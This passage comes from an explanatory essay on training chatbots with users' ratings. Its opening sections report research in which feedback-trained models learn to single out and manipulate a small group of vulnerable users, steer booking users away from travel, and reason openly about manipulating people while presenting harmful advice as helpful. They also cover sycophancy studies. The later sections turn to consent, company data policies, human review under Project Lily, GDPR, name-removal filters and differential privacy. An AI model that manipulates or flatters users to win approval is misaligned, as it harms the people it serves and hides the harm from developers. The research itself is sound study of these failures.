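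Standard tests missed most of this. The researchers used a toxicity benchmark and the sycophancy tests from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which check, for example, whether a model drops a correct answer when the user doubts it. Scores often didn't change after training, even when every simulated user had rewarded harm, and they showed no difference when only 2% had. The test questions don't contain the cues the model used to recognise its targets. A developer would have to test the model on conversations like those it trained on, which outsiders usually don't have.

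Two remedies worked only in part. One was mixing in safety data, which did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. It did improve the benchmark scores, which could give a developer false confidence.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried general instructions, a list of principles, a strict cut-off on a five-point scale of harm, and using the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught much of the harmful behaviour, but the model still learned it from borderline conversations that got through. In booking help, filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance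 by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. Users may never realise they were manipulated in this way, whereas they discover a false confirmation when they have no ticket.

Williams and colleagues also had a model write out its reasoning before answering. In that reasoning, the model almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, though it often openly discussed manipulating them. A developer who read the reasoning might notice the problem, but written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to how a model reached its answer.

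Several features of the experiment made harm more likely than it would be in a product. The researchers wrote the instructions that made users reward harmful answers, and they acknowledge that their setting for advice on actions is unrealistic. In the main runs, users' approval was the only reward, whereas OpenAI and Meta combine it with others. The 2% result comes only from the therapy conversations, where the model could see a background description that revealed the type of user. Real users are harder to read, and most never rate anything. The simulations are good evidence that this kind of training can teach a model to find and exploit a small group of users if the group exists and the model can recognise it. They can't show how many such people use a real chatbot or how often they reward harm.

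### How people rate sycophantic answers

Experiments with people can at least show whether they prefer sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 11 language models endorsed the actions of people asking for advice 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight turns.

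People who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale and were 0.61 points more willing to use it again. They were also about 1 point more convinced that they were in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Training on their ratings would have reinforced the sycophantic version, even though it made reconciliation less likely.

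However, the comparison exaggerates how much people like flattery. In a 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues explain that they instructed the other model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so people may simply have disliked being condemned. The researchers had considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral answers as approval.

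In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots: one that was sycophantic, one that challenged their views, and a neutral one that presented several points of view without taking sides. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. They mostly chose it because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether a user felt understood, found the chatbot easy to talk to or got useful advice.

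In a separate study of 1,099 people, the same team found that users blamed the other person no more after one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot than after one with the neutral chatbot. This suggests that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the disapproving model making people more contrite, although they didn't measure quite the same thing as blame.

There may also be a limit to how much agreement people like. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, three with different instructions and one with none. Each of 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended up right 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed version 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version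 8.7%. Yet people rated their satisfaction with the accurate version at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the uninstructed one, and found the accurate version less respectful and less trustworthy.

The two deliberately sycophantic versions did no better with users than the uninstructed one, which was already fairly agreeable. If that holds generally, training on ratings would push a candid model towards the usual level of flattery but not much further. But with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference. Naveed and Fain also couldn't separate agreement from tone. If people objected mainly to how the accurate version disagreed, a developer could make it more tactful without making it less accurate.

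### Would waiting help?

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Ibrahim and colleagues' largest study shows what that might achieve. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either had 12 sessions discussing personal problems with one of the three chatbots or used no chatbot. The researchers picked topics in which the user was considering something unwise, so that uncritical support could do harm.

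Users of the sycophantic chatbot kept rating their conversations as more helpful than users of the neutral one did. They also felt better afterwards, and their sense that the chatbot understood them grew. Collecting the same ratings for longer would therefore have rewarded sycophancy just as much. The researchers found the harm only when they asked about life outside the chats. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, although both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

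That difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation. To detect it reliably, a company would need roughly 400 people per version, which is easy for a popular chatbot. But the survey would produce only one figure per version, after three weeks, and wouldn't show which answers were responsible. The figure would be useful for deciding whether to release a model, but much less useful as a reward for individual answers.

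The fact that users return is also weak evidence that a model benefits them, because using it can change what they want. Experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. Training over longer horizons could even make manipulation worse, because the model has more time to influence the user. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm, but the training was unstable, and they expect that better methods would make manipulation more effective.

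A follow-up survey could instead ask whether a particular piece of advice had worked out. Ratings of real conversations suggest when this would help. For *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's researchers used a model to search more than 500,000 user-rated interactions with Claude for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, with moral judgments borrowed from the AI, or acting against their own values. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

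Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Where there were signs that the harm had actually happened, the share was still above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values or accepted a judgment that wasn't their own. The researchers identified the last two kinds of harm partly by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" from someone who had sent a message the AI wrote, so the low ratings are unsurprising.

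A survey a week later would probably catch more of this regret. It would mostly miss people who still believe something false, because they would report that the answer was fine. Many users would also ignore the survey, which brings back the problem of silence. The ratings themselves come only from people who chose to give them. They cover whole conversations, and there is no record of how the same people would have rated a better answer. The ratings show that harmful conversations can be popular, but not that users liked them because of the harm.

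### Do paid judges reward flattery too?

AI assistants were sycophantic before OpenAI trained GPT-4o with a reward based on users' thumbs ratings. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To find out whether human judgments were partly responsible for AI flattery, researchers had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each of 15,000 of Anthropic's paid comparisons differed on 23 qualities, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how much each quality affected the annotator's choice. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single quality changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers also had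 an advantage.

This is weaker evidence about paid annotators in general than it seems. As Williams and colleagues point out, the workers in that Anthropic project chatted with the model themselves, so like users they judged answers to their own messages. An annotator who rates answers to someone else's messages has less reason to be pleased when the model agrees with that person.

An outside annotator is also harder to manipulate individually than a user. The model has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. But it can use a user's messages to tailor its answer to that user, especially if it also has a memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory does so in general.

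Anthropic's researchers found a similar contrast when they tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out the same harms, and had the reward model pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. Choosing from more answers didn't change the share of harmful picks much, whereas users had rated the conversations at risk more favourably. The comparison is rough because the prompts weren't typical of real use, but it suggests that ordinary preference training doesn't remove the problem and that adding users' ratings could make it worse.

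The remaining option is a separate reward for honesty. Sharma and colleagues made a simple one from the reward model used to train Claude 2 by adding a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. When they used it to choose among candidate answers, the results were more truthful than with the unmodified model. The reward model could therefore distinguish truthful answers better than its normal scores suggested, and the change required no new human judgments.

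Such a reward has to be strong enough to outweigh users' approval, and Meta's separate safety reward didn't fully offset the effects of training on hearts. This kind of reward also works only where the judge can tell what is true. A judge can look up whether chicken is safe after a night on the counter, but if a user asks whether to apologise to their sister, the judge has only the user's side of the story.

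## Consent, privacy and control of conversation data

Paid annotators know that a company will train a model on their judgments. They agreed to the work, can stop doing it, and mostly judge text unrelated to their own lives. Someone who asks a chatbot for a quick dinner idea and objects to the answer has agreed at most to terms of service, and may not know that the objection is training data.

When a user responds to a recipe with "that's too long", a developer can't learn much from the complaint without the request and the recipe, so collecting the feedback means collecting the conversation. If the user writes "that's too long, my son is diabetic and has to eat by six", the log contains a child's medical condition. The son hasn't agreed to this, and he can't opt out through a privacy setting on his parent's account.

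### What the companies do with chats

The four largest Western chatbot providers have different rules for personal accounts. The table shows their rules in late 2026, except for Meta's entries, which date from 2024 and 2025.

| Company | Training on chats | If the user refuses | If the user rates an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On by default | New chats stay out of training | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after a refusal |
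| Anthropic | Users have to choose | Chats stay out of training, and Anthropic keeps them for 30 days instead of five years | Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| Google | On while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them | Google also collects the last 24 hours of chats, even after a refusal |
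| Meta | On | Europeans can object, but Americans have no opt-out | Meta collects the feedback along with prompts and responses |

According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, turning off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting doesn't opt a user out of all training. Voice conversations have their own control, as do the files and other context around tasks in Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI may also train on sessions in a special-access programme for sensitive security work, even when the setting is off. It doesn't train on temporary chats. When a user deletes an ordinary chat, OpenAI permanently removes it within 30 days, unless it has to keep the chat for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified it and separated it from the account.

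*Anthropic users face a new choice* (Loizos, 2025) reported that Anthropic had not trained on consumer chats before it changed its policy in 2025. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) gave existing users until October 8 to decide whether to allow training, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The switch in the pop-up was already set to "on", so people who clicked "Accept" without reading agreed to training. The new terms cover both new and resumed chats, so adding one message to an old conversation can bring all of it into training.

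Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists further changes in January and July 2026, on subjects such as health apps, connected services and identity checks. These changes did not affect users' choice about training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its usage policy, whatever the user chose.

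Google deletes saved Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period. But under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, if human reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even when the user deletes their activity. The settings also don't stop Google from anonymising chats and using the data to improve its services.

Meta gives most of its users the least control. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (November 2024) found that only people in Europe and Brazil could opt out of training, though Meta said it would not train on chats that users had deleted. A year later, PolitiFact also reported that Americans could not opt out. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that, after a change in December 2025, Facebook's privacy policy covered prompts, responses and feedback to its AI. A complaint about an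 answer can therefore affect which advertisements the user sees. Google states in its notice that it does not currently use Gemini chats to show ads, and OpenAI says it doesn't share conversations with advertisers.

Business customers mostly get the opposite default. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on their conversations unless the customer agrees. On OpenAI's developer platform, the account owner has to turn on sharing before OpenAI receives any rated conversations. Anthropic counts a thumbs rating from a commercial user as one way of agreeing to training. These defaults protect confidential work, but they add to the selection bias in the data, because consumer chats include few examples of how people use the model inside companies.

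Users who have refused training can give up more data by rating an answer than by complaining about it in the chat. If a ChatGPT user who has refused training types "that's wrong", OpenAI does not train on the message. But if the same user presses thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including anything the user wrote before the bad answer. Gemini users who have turned Keep Activity off give up even more by sending feedback, because it includes the last 24 hours of their chats, which can contain uploaded files and content from connected apps. Pressing a button is at least a deliberate act, unlike typing a complaint, but few people would guess how much data it sends.

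### Project Lily

People, as well as programs, read some of these conversations. On September 14, 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the replies (Cox, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). Leaked documents showed that the contractors were training the model to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human.

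The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, though it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get through. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that reviewers can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. It helps reviewers judge whether an answer suited the user, but also makes the user easier to recognise.

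When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company didn't answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. The disclosure is easy to miss. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explained that the company trains on conversations but didn't mention human readers. A separate page on data handling says that authorised staff and service providers may access content to improve the models unless the user has opted out, and it asks people not to enter anything they wouldn't want reviewed.

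In *Project Lily*, Cornelißen (2026) points out that the programme involved no break-in, since human rating is a standard part of training, but considers its size and its use of real chats new. The claim about real chats is doubtful, because OpenAI's contractors had already ranked answers to real customers' prompts for InstructGPT, though those customers had seen a notice. Other companies do similar work. Anthropic confirmed that people review chats from users who allow training, after account identifiers are removed. According to Google's privacy notice, reviewers read some chats and suggest better responses.

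Cox writes that most users probably don't realise this. The claim is plausible, but it is based on one worker's opinion, and a survey would be better evidence.

Project Lily also shows a drawback of one remedy for flattery. If someone other than the user judges the answers, a stranger has to read the conversation.

### What European law requires

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. One is consent, and another is "legitimate interests", which doesn't require asking the user. Google relies on legitimate interests to improve models with Gemini chats, and uses consent only for certain features, such as training on voice recordings. Meta's *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (2024) said that the company had chosen the same basis for using public posts, and that it expected to use chats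 with its AI later.

The Austrian privacy group noyb complained to 11 national regulators in June 2024 about Meta's plan to train AI on European data, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. Meta then postponed the training after comments from the Irish regulator, which supervises it in the EU, according to Ísland.is' *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans’ personal data* (2025). In April 2025 it went ahead, and this time included people's questions to Meta AI. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta promised to notify people in its apps and by email, with a form for objecting.

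The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published an opinion on AI models in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. It accepted that legitimate interests can justify training if three conditions are met. The company must have a real and lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The last condition depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect.

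The result for user feedback differs at each step. Improving a product is an acceptable interest. Necessity depends on how the feedback is used. A company checking only whether a new version is better can count how often users copy a response or complain, without keeping anyone's text, but training on a complaint requires the conversation. The case is weakest on users' expectations, because users may know little about human review of their conversations.

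The opinion also states that a model is anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant, even if it contains no readable database. Regulators should check this case by case. If the training was unlawful and the model isn't anonymous, its later use may be unlawful too. The board didn't rule on any particular company. Windows Central's *Meta, Facebook, and Instagram AI is coming for EU data* reports that Meta "appreciated" the opinion.

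In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's urgent request to stop Meta from training AI on public posts. The ruling is weaker support for training on private chats, because people who post publicly have already made their words available to everyone.

The EU's Court of Justice decided the other case, *EDPS v SRB*, in September 2025. An EU banking authority had passed people's comments to a consultancy with code numbers in place of names. The court accepted that such data might not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone. But the duty to inform people applies when the organisation collects the data, and depends on what that organisation knows. Constantin concludes that OpenAI must still tell users about its contractors, even if it hides usernames from them. That seems right, but no court has ruled on Project Lily, and OpenAI could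 argue that it already informs users through its help pages and privacy policy.

Two problems remain even if a company passes the three steps. First, the GDPR gives extra protection to data on health, religion, sexuality and similar matters, and legitimate interests are not enough to justify using it. People tell chatbots about all of these, and a company can't know in advance which conversations will include them. Second, people have a right to object, after which the company must stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The company can leave a conversation out of future training, but removing its influence from a finished model could require training the model again.

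### What removing names can do

OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a version of the program it uses to remove personal details. It reads a text once and marks eight kinds of information, including names, addresses, dates, account numbers and passwords. On a standard test, it found 98% of these details.

A 2% miss rate adds up over a long conversation. If a conversation contains five identifiers and the filter has an independent 98% chance of catching each, it will miss at least one about 10% of the time. The miss rate may also be higher on unfamiliar text. On one specialised kind of text, the filter's F1 score was 54% before OpenAI trained it further on similar examples and 96% afterwards. OpenAI uses a specially trained version for its own work and hasn't published how well it does on ChatGPT conversations.

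The eight categories also leave out most of what makes a conversation private. "I'm the only vet in the village and I've started drinking at work" contains no name, address or number, but the neighbours would know who wrote it. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues found identifying details in 48% of the translation requests in WildChat, because people paste in whole letters and emails. They also found that a search for such details misses sensitive subjects like drug use and sexual preferences.

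A stricter filter could remove these too, but it would often remove the reason for the feedback. If a user with kidney disease objects that a recipe has too much potassium, a reviewer who can't see the diagnosis may think the complaint is wrong. OpenAI describes the filter as one component of a larger system and "not an anonymization tool".

### Memorisation and differential privacy

A model can also repeat its training data to strangers. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and after a while it began to produce other text, some of it copied from its training data. They spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 passages, some with real people's contact details. The passages came from the web and not from users' chats, but the experiment shows that training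 a chatbot to be helpful doesn't erase what it memorised earlier.

The privacy risk of training on feedback depends on the training method. Most methods for learning from replies adjust the probability of the assistant's answer, not the user's message, which makes the model less likely to repeat the message. But answers often contain what the user wrote. If someone asks for a letter to their employer about a diagnosis, the letter will include the diagnosis. If they then praise the letter, a model trained to imitate praised answers is trained on its exact text.

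When conversations are used to train a reward model, the policy learns from them less directly. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* that the policy was much less likely to memorise data used for the reward model and reinforcement learning than data used for direct imitation. A method related to direct preference optimisation led to more memorisation than RLHF did. Their data was computer code, so the size of the difference may not carry over to conversations.

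Differential privacy limits the risk mathematically. Suppose a company trains one model with your conversation and another without it. The training is ε-differentially private if, for every possible result S,

P(S with your conversation) ≤ e^ε · P(S without it).

The algorithm caps how much any one conversation can change the model in each update, then adds random noise. The versions used for language models also allow a small probability that the guarantee fails. If a model would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of stating your secret without training on your conversation, ε = 1 keeps the chance below about 2.7 in 1,000 with that training. With ε = 8, the multiplier is almost 3,000, so the formula sets no limit in this example, although the real risk may still be small.

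The protection applies to a single record, and the company decides what counts as one. If each conversation has ε = 0.5 and a user discusses their divorce in ten of them, the combined ε is 5 and the multiplier is 148. The company could instead protect all of a user's conversations together, which would require more noise. The guarantee for that user would still not cover any conversations their sister or lawyer had with the same chatbot about the divorce.

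Simple counts lose very little accuracy under these protections. With ε = 1, a company can publish how many of 1,000 users copied an answer after adding noise that typically changes the count by about one. When a model is trained on text, the protections reduce its performance much more, mainly on unusual requests. The cap and the noise limit each person's influence, so a preference that only a few users express is likely to disappear.

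Differential privacy limits what people can learn from the finished model, and removing names limits what they can learn from the text. A company that does both still has the original conversations until it deletes them, and neither measure affects a contractor who reads those originals.

### Who holds the data

Conversation data goes to companies that already have users. Cox puts ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million. If each had one conversation a week, OpenAI would collect more conversations in an hour than the 4.8 million in the latest version of WildChat. Many users will have opted out, but a tenth of those conversations would still match WildChat within a day.

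Control of this feedback matters more than its quantity, because only a company with a live product can collect users' reactions to its current model. A company without one can buy comparisons made by paid raters from the same suppliers as its competitors, but it can't buy reactions to a model that has no users. The advantage could grow, since better models attract more users, who supply more feedback. How much it grows depends on how much the feedback improves the model, which is still disputed.

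Users have some power to move their data. ChatGPT users with personal accounts can download their history. Google lets people import chats from other assistants into Gemini. Its privacy notice also covers the imported chats, so users who switch may give Google the feedback they gave another company.

ShareLM, a project by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, lets people donate their conversations with AI models to the public. Volunteers install a browser extension that records their chats on several companies' websites. They can rate whole conversations or single responses, and delete any conversation before it leaves their computer. The project publishes the rest together with existing public collections, in one format. In 2024 the combined collection had more than two million conversations with over 40 models, and most of those conversations came from the existing collections.

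*The future of open human feedback* (2025), by a larger group that includes the same three researchers, addresses why anyone would keep contributing. It proposes an approach based on open-source software and citizen science. A community with a shared need, such as speakers of a small language, would use a specialised model, and their feedback would improve it for them. The feedback would also go into a common pool that anyone could train on. Contributors would then benefit sooner than they do from a general donation to research.

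The proposal gives people a real choice, but it has limits. People who install an extension to donate their chats are unlikely to resemble other users. Somebody has to pay to run the models and keep retraining them, or the pool will go out of date like any other dataset. An open pool is also an easy target for people who want to plant false claims. A published conversation is hard to withdraw because others may already have copied it. Large companies can train on the pool too, so it helps outsiders without necessarily closing the gap between them and those companies.

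### Is it acceptable not to ask?

The companies argue that everyone benefits. OpenAI says that training on conversations makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer, and Meta says its models need Europeans' data to reflect European languages and cultures. Users who opt out also get the improved model, so if a company asked each person for permission, many might want the benefit without contributing.

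Selection bias is a better argument for having data sharing on by default. If only a tenth of users opt in and most of them are programmers, the model learns what programmers like. Leaving sharing on by default keeps more ordinary users in the data.

The need for representative data is a reason to include most people, but it doesn't justify leaving them uninformed. A company could include users by default and still tell every one of them plainly, on the screen where they type, that it trains on their chats and that people may read some of them. If few users then opted out, the data would be about as representative as before, and if many did, the company would learn that it had been using their conversations against their wishes.

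Critics such as noyb want companies to ask users before training on their conversations. An unchanged default setting is poor evidence of agreement because the user may never have considered it. Search engines learned from clicks for years without much protest, but a click reveals far less than a conversation about the user's marriage. The promised benefit of training on users' feedback is also uncertain. If a developer can do about as well by ignoring a user's complaint and having a better model answer the original request, it is harder to claim that the complaint was necessary, though the developer would still need the request.

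The permission a company needs should depend on what it does with the data. Counting how often people copy answers exposes almost nothing, so a clear notice seems enough. Letting contractors read whole conversations, or training a model to imitate answers that contain users' details, exposes much more. For those uses, a company could ask a random sample of users for permission to use a particular conversation, show them what it would keep, and pay them. Some would refuse, which would bring back part of the selection bias, but the company would at least know how many refused.
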